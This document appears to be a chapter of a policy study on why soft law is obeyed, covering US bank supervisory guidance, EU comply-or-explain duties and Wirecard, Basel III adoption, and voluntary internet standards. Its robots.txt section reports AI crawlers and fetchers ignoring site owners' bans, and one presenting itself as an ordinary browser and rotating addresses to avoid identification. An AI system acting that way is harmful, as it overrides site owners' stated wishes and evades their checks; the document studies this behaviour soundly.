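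The timing is stronger evidence that banks responded to the guidance. Banks far above the thresholds began to shrink their property lending as soon as the agencies published the proposal, and shrank it twice as fast once the guidance was final. Banks only slightly above the thresholds waited for the final text. They may have hoped that lobbying would raise the thresholds enough to spare them. This pattern would be hard to explain if banks were reacting only to a weaker market. Bassett and Marsh also found no similar change at banks with heavy property lending during or after the 2001 recession. The size of the effect is less certain, because banks with the most property loans also had the most to lose in the crash, which gave them a reason to cut lending even without the guidance.

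Many banks also fell below the thresholds by raising capital. Among the surviving banks that moved below the 300% threshold, capital typically grew by more than 50%, so they could better absorb losses. But banks above the thresholds lent less to businesses and more to households. Guidance can therefore shift risk between parts of the same bank as well as between lenders.

Precision probably helped compliance. A bank and its examiner could both calculate the 2006 ratios from the bank's regular reports. The 2013 markers applied to individual loans and depended on forecasts of the borrower's earnings and partly on each bank's own definition of a leveraged loan. This gave banks more room to dispute how the guidance applied, though the clarification removed some of it.

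### How the leveraged lending guidance lost its standing

The first serious setback for the leveraged lending guidance came under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which is not a banking law. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can use a fast procedure to overturn it. The agencies that issued the guidance had not sent it to Congress because they did not consider it a rule. Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether they were right.

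The agencies argued that their leveraged lending guidance created no binding standards and only explained how they would use their discretion. They told the GAO that any enforcement action would need a separate finding that a bank had done something unsafe or unsound. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), the GAO accepted that the guidance was a non-binding statement of policy. It concluded that the guidance was still a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because the Act covers nearly any agency statement meant to carry out, interpret or prescribe law or policy in future.

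The agencies could then have sent the guidance to Congress, turned it into a regulation or dropped it. They did none of these for eight years, though their leaders began to play it down. In February 2018 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, stressed to Congress that the guidance was not binding. Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, said that banks had a right to make leveraged loans if they had enough capital, managed the loans properly and stayed safe. At Powell's hearing, a congressman raised reports that examiners had told banks to treat the guidance as binding.

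In September 2018 the agencies issued a joint statement on the role of supervisory guidance, and in 2021, after a petition from two banking associations, they turned it into formal rules. The rules are hard law, but they bind the agencies rather than the banks. An agency may not base enforcement action on guidance, and examiners may not criticise a bank for "violating" it. The agencies also agreed to limit their use of numerical thresholds and to treat any that remained as examples only.

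The 2021 rules thus restrict clear numbers and the prospect of criticism, two of the things that seem to have made banks respond to the earlier guidance. This benefits banks that objected to unofficial lawmaking, but it also leaves supervisors with a weaker tool when they see a risk building and don't have time to write a regulation.

The OCC and the FDIC withdrew from the leveraged lending guidance on 5 December 2025. They said it was overly restrictive, had unintentionally covered loans to financially strong companies, and had pushed lending from regulated banks to nonbanks. They also cited the failure to send it to Congress.

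The research supports that last point for the period just after the clarification. It is weaker evidence that the guidance caused the much larger private credit market of 2025, because the main studies stop in 2015 or 2016. Private credit also kept growing after 2018, by which time supervisors had stopped pressing banks to follow the guidance. If the guidance had been the main cause, banks should have started to win back the business then.

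The two agencies replaced the numerical markers with general principles. Under these principles, a bank should set its own definition of a leveraged loan, decide how much risk it wants, and consider whether a borrower can reduce its debt "over a reasonable period". The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025) states that examiners will still review banks' lending standards and loan ratings. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the text is now less precise, but delegation remains high. An examiner can still object to a loan to a company whose debt is seven times its earnings, but neither the examiner nor the bank has a published figure to cite.

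### The Federal Reserve and lending since the withdrawal

The Federal Reserve did not join the other two agencies in December 2025 and declined to comment. White & Case cited reports that it was likely to follow. Until it does, parts of the same banking group could be subject to different guidance, because the OCC supervises a national bank and the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company. The practical difference is probably small, because the 2021 rules also bind the Federal Reserve.

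It is not yet clear whether banks have won back leveraged loans since the withdrawal. In 2026, politicians and supervisors were more concerned about bank lending to nonbanks. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report found that this lending had grown over the past decade, though information about the market is limited (Volkova 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). In June, members of a House committee questioned bank regulators about the risks (Campbell 2026, *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks*).

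The Federal Reserve sent mixed signals that autumn. On 1 October, Governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that more information was needed (Volkova (2026), in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Four days later, Dimauro (2026), in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*, reported that the Federal Reserve was looking into how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued private-credit loans, and asking about their total exposure, risk management and collateral quality. Such exposure is the connection between banks and nonbanks that Kim's group had noticed after the 2014 clarification. The review also shows how much pressure a supervisor can put on banks by asking questions, whatever happens to its guidance.

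### Model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk is the risk of losses because a model is wrong or because staff use it for something it doesn't suit. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on managing this risk. The Federal Reserve's version is usually called SR 11-7. Under the guidance, supervisors expected banks to keep track of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and keep checking them in use. The FDIC adopted the same guidance in 2017.

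Nobody outside the agencies can say how many banks complied with SR 11-7, because the evidence is in confidential examination reports. In 2025 the OCC announced that its guidance should not be interpreted as requiring community banks to validate their models every year. This suggests that some banks or examiners had been treating it as a requirement.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The new guidance still covers model development, testing, monitoring and internal controls, as well as models bought from outside suppliers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they want each bank to fit its practices to its own risks.

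The biggest change is that, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2021 rules already required something close to this, but the agencies have now put it in the announcement of the guidance, where a bank's compliance staff and examiners will both see it.

The guidance still has some force. An examiner can't criticise a bank for departing from the text but can still criticise it for an unsafe practice, and a bank that loses money because nobody tested a pricing model may have engaged in one. The guidance is also the best public account of what supervisors consider sound, so a bank that follows it is less likely to be surprised. Large banks have spent fifteen years building teams to do this work, and they will probably keep most of it and drop some routine checks on less important models. Smaller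 banks have more reason to cut back because the agencies have told most of them that the guidance is not mainly for them.

In the decision rule, p for ignoring the guidance itself has fallen towards zero, so a bank's remaining reasons to comply are the underlying law and its own interest in having models that work. Measuring the effect would require examination findings from before and after April 2026. The agencies have these and could publish them in aggregate without naming a bank.

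### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not a chatbot that summarises their files for a loan officer or an AI agent that gathers their documents and prepares a decision.

The agencies' reason was that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", which advocates of soft law usually give as the reason to issue guidance. The agencies may still have had good grounds to wait. SR 11-7 stayed in force for fifteen years, so a hasty text on AI agents could have remained in force after the systems it described were obsolete. But banks have to decide now how to test such systems, and they have lost the text that many of them might have adapted.

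Banks' use of AI is still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. Examiners could still criticize a bank for an unsafe practice if it let an untested AI agent approve loans, but the bank would have less idea in advance of what they would accept.

In the April announcement, the agencies said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request invites comments but sets no expectations for banks. If the agencies then issue guidance on AI, the 2021 rules will also apply to it, so examiners will not be able to criticise a bank simply for ignoring the guidance.

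## Does a duty to comply or explain work?

A duty to comply or explain makes national authorities take a public position on each guideline, and most say they comply. The duty reveals much less about what they do afterwards. Germany had reported that it could not follow two EU guidelines on checking companies' accounts, but after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, reviewers found the most serious failures under other guidelines.

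### The procedure

Three EU agencies use comply or explain: the EBA for banking, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for securities markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) for insurance and pensions. All three follow the procedure that led to the French supervisor's notice in *FBF v ACPR*.

1. The agency drafts a guideline, normally after a public consultation, and its board votes on it. The voting members are the heads of the national authorities, and a qualified majority is enough.
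2. The agency publishes the guideline in all official EU languages. As the EBA explains, this starts a two-month deadline.
3. Each national authority, which must "make every effort" to comply, reports its answer and gives reasons for any refusal.
4. The agency publishes a table of the answers. It has to disclose every refusal, but it can choose whether to publish the reasons.

Banks and other firms have to report on their own compliance only if the guideline requires it.

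The guideline is soft law, but the duty to answer it is hard law. A national authority that refuses to comply and gives its reasons has met the only part of the duty that is easy to check, because "every effort" is too vague to measure.

### Declared compliance in 2016

Baran, Eckhardt and colleagues (2016), in *European Supervisory Authorities*, counted the national authorities' answers as they stood on 1 July 2016.

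| Agency | Declared compliance | How the study treated unclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBA | 84.74% | Partial compliance and missing answers counted as non-compliance |
| ESMA | 96.31% | "Not applicable" left out |
| EIOPA | 99.13% | "Not applicable" left out |

The gap between banking and insurance is probably smaller than it looks. EIOPA usually splits a guideline into parts that authorities can accept or reject separately. If an authority accepts nine of ten parts, EIOPA's table shows nine acceptances and one refusal. The EBA would record the same position as one case of partial compliance, which the study counted as a refusal. The EBA also had no "not applicable" category for guidelines about a type of firm that a country doesn't have.

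The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, produced the study for an initiative representing Munich's financial centre. It argued that guidelines had become "almost binding in nature" and that the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, should be able to stop the agencies from developing them. High compliance rates support that argument. However, counting partial answers as refusals lowered the EBA's rate, so there is no sign that the think tank inflated the figures.

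Baran and colleagues suggest that authorities comply partly because the agencies publish refusals. Another explanation is that national experts prepare the guidelines and the heads of their authorities vote on them. Few authorities will vote for something they can't do, so some guidelines may describe what most supervisors already did. The study has no baseline from before the guidelines, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

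### What an explained refusal looks like

ESMA's guidelines on how national authorities should check companies' sustainability reports are a recent example. ESMA's *Guidelines Compliance Table* (2025), dated 12 November, lists 15 of the 31 authorities as complying, 11 as intending to comply and five as not complying.

| Country | What the authority refused | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | The guideline on powers and resources | Confidentiality law and unclear responsibilities prevent it from properly supervising the private panel that does part of the work |
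| Denmark (business authority) | Five guidelines on choosing and examining companies | It currently studies themes across companies instead of checking individual ones |
| France | All of them | It will comply once every national authority has the legal basis to supervise these reports |
| Netherlands | Parts of two guidelines | It needs a civil court judge to use some of the powers |
| Norway | Five guidelines, mostly on choosing and examining companies | It has no suitable selection method and was focusing on themes in 2025 |

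These explanations are useful because they show which authorities lack a legal power and which have made a choice. Dutch legislators could remove the obstacle in the Netherlands. The Danish authority could change its own priorities, and has promised to comply fully by 2027. France's refusal depends on what other countries do.

Declared compliance is 84% if "intends to comply" counts as compliance and 48% if it doesn't. Several of the 11 authorities that intended to comply, including Germany's, were waiting for their countries to write the underlying EU directive into national law. After a guideline's application date, ESMA counts an authority that still only intends to comply as non-compliant, unless the necessary legislation is under way or the country has no firms or products of the relevant type.

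A formal answer can also understate what an authority does. Hungary's central bank answered only that it "intended" to comply, because it had not yet changed its internal rules, but it had already used the guidelines to analyse companies' reports for 2024.

The authorities that said yes gave much less information. Seven of the 15 added no comment, and the procedure doesn't require one. ESMA relies on what the authorities tell it and accepts no responsibility for the content.

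### Wirecard: from declared to actual compliance

Wirecard belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's leading listed companies. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and it filed for insolvency within days.

Germany then had a two-tier system for checking listed companies' accounts. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined them first. BaFin, the state financial supervisor, could ask FREP to examine a company and could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. ESMA had issued guidelines on this kind of supervision in 2014. At the European Commission's request, it later investigated how FREP and BaFin had applied seven of them between January 2015 and August 2020.

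ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) used four grades: fully, largely, partially or not meeting expectations. "Partially" means that severe deficiencies left some material risks unaddressed.

| Subject of the guideline | BaFin | FREP |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and resources | Fully | Fully |
| Independence | Partially | Fully |
| Choosing companies to examine | Largely in 2015–2018, fully in 2019–2020 | Partially in 2015–2018, fully in 2019–2020 |
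| Examination procedures | Not applicable in 2015–2018, largely in 2019–2020 | Partially in 2015–2018, largely in 2019–2020 |
| Materiality (which errors could influence investors) | Same as for examination procedures | Same as for examination procedures |
| Following up on corrections | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Raising new accounting issues with other countries | Fully | Fully |

BaFin had reported that it could not follow two other guidelines for legal reasons. It had no power to make a company reissue its accounts or correct them in later accounts, and German confidentiality law kept its decisions out of the case extracts that ESMA publishes for other supervisors.

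BaFin had been open about these two obstacles, but neither concerned the main failures. FREP did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, despite allegations in the international press. When it examined the 2014 accounts, it did too little to test similar allegations. In early 2019 the media questioned whether Wirecard's reported revenue from business handled by outside partners was real. FREP and BaFin did not extend their examination to that business until October.

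BaFin had different problems with independence. Some members of its market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings. It also reported to the Finance Ministry in such detail, sometimes before acting, that the reviewers saw a heightened risk of political influence, though they found no concrete evidence that the ministry had exerted any.

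Even an accurate compliance table would not have shown the failure to select Wirecard, because an authority can adopt a guideline and still apply it badly. The reviewers accepted that the German method for choosing companies matched the guideline and that both bodies had followed it, but they disagreed with the judgement that press allegations against Wirecard were not a sign of risk.

ESMA had also examined Germany in 2017, in a review of seven countries. That review found the same two legal obstacles and warned that confidentiality rules made it harder for BaFin and FREP to exchange information. All of these problems remained three years later. ESMA could recommend changes but had no direct supervisory powers over financial reporting. Its recommendations seem to have had more effect elsewhere. PwC Plus' *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the peer review on the guidelines* reports that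 most of seven national authorities had improved, although some still had staffing difficulties.

The Wirecard case can't show how often authorities misreport their compliance, because ESMA investigated it only after the company had collapsed. The reviewers knew the outcome, though they say they tried to guard against hindsight. Better compliance might not have exposed the fraud, since ESMA does not expect these supervisors to look for fraud without some indication of it. In this case, though, journalists had been publishing such indications for years.

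### The reform and the 2024 follow-up

Germany abolished the two-tier system and gave all the work to BaFin. Vixio's *EU Financial Supervisor Satisfied With Germany's Post-Wirecard Progress* (2024) describes BaFin's wider powers to demand information and conduct searches and forensic investigations, and strict rules on its employees' investments. BaFin declared full compliance with the guidelines as of January 2022.

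ESMA had planned to review the changes two years after its 2020 report but did not publish the follow-up until July 2024. BaFin's representatives left the room when ESMA's board discussed the draft, according to the minutes (ESMA, 2024). ESMA concluded that BaFin now fully complied, according to its statement as republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). Concerns remained about BaFin's independence from the ministry and its limited ability to check what employees own. *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, an opinion piece in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, predicted that these criticisms would have no consequences.

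The follow-up is good evidence that Germany removed the legal obstacles, but weaker evidence that BaFin would detect another fraud like Wirecard's. ESMA cautioned that the new system still had to be "fully and effectively implemented".

Although the obstacles had been explained publicly, German legislators left them in place for about seven years and acted only after the Wirecard scandal. In its 2025 refusal, Austria describes a similar arrangement, in which confidentiality rules limit the state authority's control over a private review panel. Readers who remember Wirecard can recognise the risk from the published table, but neither ESMA nor the Austrian supervisor can change Austrian law.

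### Bank capital standards between countries

Countries also use publicity and peer review to hold one another to bank capital standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, counting the EU and eight of its member states separately. Its standards have no legal force, but members commit to adopting them through national law. The EU does this by legislation and the US banking agencies by regulation, so the resulting rules bind banks.

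The Committee published the final part of its Basel III reforms between 2017 and 2019. These reforms mostly change how banks measure risk, which determines how much capital they need. For example, large banks may use their own models, but a new "output floor" limits how much the models can lower their risk-weighted assets. If the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank must count at least €72.5 billion, even if its own models give a lower figure.

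The Basel Committee uses information from its members to track whether each has published the rules and brought them into force. Assessment teams also compare the national rules with the Basel text and grade them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2025 the UK's rules on stable funding and large exposures (lending too much to one borrower) were "largely compliant", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

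These assessments have led many members to correct their rules. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that national authorities had addressed most of 98 flaws in their versions of Basel III. But a bad grade carries no penalty. In 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because they exempted many derivatives contracts from a capital charge, and the EU has kept that exemption.

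The final reforms were due on 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2025, the revised standards on credit risk and operational risk and the output floor were in force in around 80% of 27 jurisdictions (the Basel Committee no longer updates its information on Russia). The figure was nearly 40% for market risk, which covers losses on trading, according to the Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025). The 80% figure counts one EU regulation nine times, and counting the EU once would reduce it to roughly 70%.

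Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third of jurisdictions had brought all the revised standards fully into force by then. The Basel Committee (2026) announced in March that about 75% had implemented the standards or would do so shortly. As with ESMA's table, the figure depends heavily on whether it includes those that only intend to comply.

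This level of adoption is high for standards that nobody can enforce, though it came late. Members helped write the standards, which probably makes adoption easier, but they also worry about putting their own banks at a disadvantage. In 2025 the EU postponed its market risk rules for a second time, to January 2027, and the UK delayed its whole package to the same date. Both were concerned that the US had not yet acted.

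The US agencies proposed their version in 2023. In March 2026 they withdrew it and issued a new one, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The earlier version could have raised large banks' capital requirements by 20%, while the new one would cut them by about 5%, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. A cut does not necessarily breach the Basel standards, which are minimums that countries may exceed.

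The new US Basel III proposal contained no implementation deadline. Bautzer and Wilkes, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026), report that this would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get resources to prepare. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was getting ready to finalise the rules, nearly four years after they were due (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Basel Committee plans to publish assessments of the US in 2027 and 2029.

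## When are internet standards followed without a law?

Companies and network operators follow an internet standard without a law when they gain from it immediately. Every browser requests web pages in a common format because a browser that used a different one couldn't load them. Companies and operators are less likely to follow standards that mostly protect other people. Many networks still send out data with false return addresses, more than 25 years after engineers published a remedy, and OpenAI's page fetcher doesn't read the file in which site owners ask robots to stay out.

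### How the IETF makes standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a body of engineers that writes many of the internet's core protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. An engineer posts a draft, and a working group revises it in public until the group's chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", meaning that participants have dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree. After a final call for comments from the whole IETF, a steering group approves the text and the IETF publishes it as an RFC (Request for Comments). Participants also value working software, so they often know whether a standard works before they finish it.

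RFCs often use the word "MUST" in capitals, but it only describes what a product has to do to conform. The IETF doesn't inspect products or punish companies that deviate.

Standards that let machines communicate rarely need a law to be followed, because the benefit of complying (B in the decision rule above) is large and immediate. A web server that uses the common protocol can reach every browser in the world on its first day. If a server gets the protocol wrong, its customers see it fail.

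Adoption is much slower when the benefit depends on others adopting first. The IETF published IPv6 in 1995 because the older internet addresses were going to run out. But a network that adopted IPv6 still needed old addresses to reach networks that hadn't, so early adopters paid to run two systems and gained little. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6.

### False source addresses

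Every packet of data carries a source address and a destination address. Routers normally need only the destination to deliver it, so a sender can put in a false source. Attackers use this to send small requests to thousands of servers, with a victim's address as the source. The servers send much larger replies to the victim, which can knock it offline.

Source address validation blocks packets with forged source addresses. In BCP 38, a "best current practice" from 2000, the IETF asks networks to drop packets from their customers if the customer has no right to use the source address. The operator pays for the work and risks blocking a legitimate customer by mistake. The filtering protects potential victims on other networks, but the operator's own customers remain exposed to attacks from networks that don't filter.

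Many operators therefore don't block outgoing traffic with false source addresses. In the Spoofer project, run by researchers in San Diego, volunteers test the networks they use. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks let such traffic out. The researchers wrote to operators and persuaded some to fix the problem, but far more did not fix it.

There is little sign of improvement since then. *Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 sets of measurements and found a clear upward trend in networks carrying packets from addresses that should never appear on the public internet, such as those used inside home networks. These are among the easiest false addresses to filter. A network that lets them through may still block other false addresses, so the trend is only indirect evidence of whether networks follow BCP 38.

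Incentives don't fully explain compliance, though. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) distinguishes outbound filtering from inbound filtering, which keeps packets with false addresses from entering a network. Inbound filtering was less common in the Spoofer data, even though it protects the network that installs it. At least two-thirds of the tested networks accepted packets from outside that carried one of the network's own addresses as their source. Operators may not notice this gap until someone attacks them, whereas a server that can't communicate with browsers fails immediately.

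### Signed routing records and MANRS

Networks announce which addresses they can deliver to, and by default other networks accept these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement spread beyond Pakistan, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) protects against such errors in two steps. First, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network that may announce the block. Other networks then check announcements against these records and drop any that conflict, a practice called route origin validation.

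Signing has spread further than validation. MANRS (2023), a voluntary routing security programme, reported that signed records covered more than half of announced IPv6 address space for the first time in 2022. Signed records reached half of IPv4 routes in May 2024. *SoK* (2024), a review of RPKI research, cites a 2023 measurement in which 12.3% of the networks analysed fully enforced validation.

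The two steps have different incentives. Signing a record takes little effort and protects the signer's own addresses. Validation protects a network's customers from some misdirected traffic, but much of the benefit goes to the address holders. It also cuts those customers off from any website whose owner has signed an incorrect record.

The 12.3% figure understates the protection, however, because large networks carry traffic for many smaller ones. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) found direct evidence of validation at nine of the largest carriers, and networks that enforced it strictly tended to be large. When a big carrier starts dropping invalid routes, signing becomes more valuable for everyone else. By that study's method, 30.3% of European networks enforced validation, against 23.5% in North America and 11.3% elsewhere. Europe may be ahead of North America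 partly because its address registry promoted validation more actively.

MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security) asks its members to filter false routing announcements and to register their own routes. It recommends but does not require source address validation, the measure that least benefits the network that adopts it.

MANRS members do seem to behave better than other networks. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022), the first independent study of the programme, found that over 83% of members met the filtering requirement in May 2022 and over 95% met the registration requirement. In slides on the research, Du adds that members were more effective than non-members at filtering invalid routes, though some large members had not registered all their own routes. *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018) had also suggested that members filtered more strictly.

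None of this shows that joining MANRS changed anyone's behaviour. The programme checks applicants before admitting them, which almost guarantees a selection effect. MANRS wrote that it could not claim the 2022 milestone as a direct result of its work.

### What robots.txt does

A robots.txt file is a plain text file in which a website's owner lists what automated visitors may read. Site owners have used it since 1994, and the IETF made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. A simple file might look like this:

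```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The first two lines ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from the whole site. The rest asks all other robots to avoid one folder and to wait 30 seconds between pages. (The delay is a common addition that the official standard does not include.)

The robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler, the program that visits and copies pages. The server will send a page to any visitor that requests it, whether or not the visitor has read the file. A crawler's operator also chooses the name the crawler gives, so the operator can use the name of an ordinary browser.

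Search engines had good reason to comply anyway, because they needed publishers' goodwill. Publishers, in turn, wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI answers weaken this exchange. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Publishers have responded with restrictions. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot by July 2025.

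A ban doesn't always reflect a decision by the site's owner. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), most website owners don't write their own robots.txt file, because their hosting or publishing platform generates it. Squarespace allows AI crawlers unless the owner selects a setting, while the Polish shop platform IdoSell bans them unless the merchant changes one.

### Which AI crawlers comply?

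In the best experiment, from early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt file of a busy website at their university every two weeks (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). The original file restricted almost nothing. The second asked for a 30-second delay between pages, the third limited most robots to one section of the site, and the fourth banned most of them. Average compliance fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the partial restriction and 26% for the ban.

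Under the total ban, a robot that complied would request only the robots.txt file itself. The results varied enormously between operators.

| Robot | Operator and purpose | Had the operator promised to comply? | Compliance with the total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training data | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training data | Yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetching pages for users | Yes | 100% |
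| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple, AI search | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training data | No | 3% |

Promises predicted conduct fairly well here, with Applebot the clear exception. But the results come from one site, and impostors using a well-known robot's name may be responsible for some of the bad behaviour. Robots that fully complied with the ban didn't always follow milder rules. Only 31% of GPTBot's requests and 13% of ChatGPT-User's respected the partial restriction.

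Since then, the main dispute has moved from training crawlers to fetchers, which load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the promise to follow robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI now says robots.txt rules may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google describes its own fetchers similarly in its documentation. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

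Chen and colleagues tested fetchers between September and November 2026 by asking AI services about pages on the researchers' own websites. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers did not see OpenAI's fetcher, or that of Grok's developer xAI, read the file. The file allowed everything, so the test could not show whether a fetcher would obey a ban, although one that never reads the file could do so only by chance.

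OpenAI's argument is somewhat persuasive, since nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt. But Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions, which a browser loading a page for one person doesn't do.

Naming a robot in robots.txt doesn't help if the robot doesn't identify itself. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and used a new internet address for almost every request, spread across about 1,260 networks. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each visiting robot a slightly different version of 20 websites and then asked chatbots about the content. Six of the 18 chatbots repeated text that only visitors with generic browser names had received. Ten repeated text that search engines' crawlers had collected, so a site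 owner might have to leave search results to keep content away from those chatbots.

When Seiden and colleagues later banned all robots, most of the chatbots still returned the sites' content. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the ban, because search engines or the AI companies had already stored the pages.

The content licensing company TollBit (2025) reported that the share of AI robots' requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the end of that year it was 30%, according to Digiday. Part of the rise may come from site owners writing more bans, which makes more requests count as violations. TollBit also counts requests from fetchers whose operators say that the file doesn't apply to them, and it has a commercial interest in showing that publishers need more than robots.txt.

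TollBit found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures counted requests and were not limited to Europe or to fetchers, so the difference doesn't mean the problem halved. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their files.

### Courts, copyright and blocking

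American courts have so far given robots.txt little legal force of its own. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, arguing partly that ignoring the file meant circumventing a technical protection, which US copyright law forbids. Judge Sidney Stein rejected this argument in December 2025. Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* quotes his reasoning that the instructions are "merely requests" and that a crawler can reach the page by disregarding them. He also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations on this point because they would not have saved the claim (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein on robots.txt*).

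The ruling leaves other legal claims open. Ziff Davis's case was only partly dismissed, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes breach of contract as the second main theory. A bot's failure to identify itself accurately may not be enough to win an injunction either. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it as an AI agent.

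In the EU, robots.txt can have more legal weight. A 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that right, which for online content should be done in machine-readable form. A ban in robots.txt can serve as that reservation, so copying despite the ban may be infringement. Newer signals are more specific. In 2025, the network company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which lets site owners refuse AI training in a single line of robots.txt. The IETF is working on its own standard for such preferences.

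Some site owners now block crawlers instead of relying on robots.txt. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and user-driven AI agents from pages with advertising on new customers' sites. More than 20% of web domains use its network, though the new default doesn't apply to all of them. Blocking works even if an operator ignores robots.txt, but Cloudflare first has to recognise the robot, which is hard when it looks like a household browser. Sites that keep AI companies out may also lose readers. PPC Land cites a study by Rutgers and Wharton researchers in which news publishers that banned AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

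### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two browser signals allow a rare comparison between a voluntary request and a similar one backed by law. Both let people set a preference once in their browser, which then sends it to every website they visit.

The major browsers had added Do Not Track, a predecessor of Global Privacy Control, by 2012, but websites and advertisers never agreed on what "tracking" meant. After Microsoft switched the signal on by default, advertising groups argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. A California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but they could lawfully ignore it. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang et al., 2025) attributes Do Not Track's low adoption to the lack of any duty to comply. The group developing the standard closed in 2019, and Firefox later removed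 the setting.

Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal launched in 2020, relies on the California Consumer Privacy Act. That law gives Californians the right to stop larger businesses from selling their personal data or sharing it for targeted advertising, and these businesses must treat GPC as a valid request to stop. The Cybersecurity Law Report counted ten states that would require websites to honour GPC or a similar signal by the end of 2025.

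Researchers usually measure compliance by sending the signal and checking whether the site records an opt-out in a "privacy string", a short code that advertising companies can read.

| Date | Websites counted | Share that opted the user out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sites with a "do not sell" link | 12% |
| December 2023 | Sites that seem to sell or share data and use a privacy string | 44% |
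| April 2024 | The same | 45% |
| August 2025 | Popular sites with the older type of string | 47% |
| August 2025 | Popular sites with the newer type of string | 47% |

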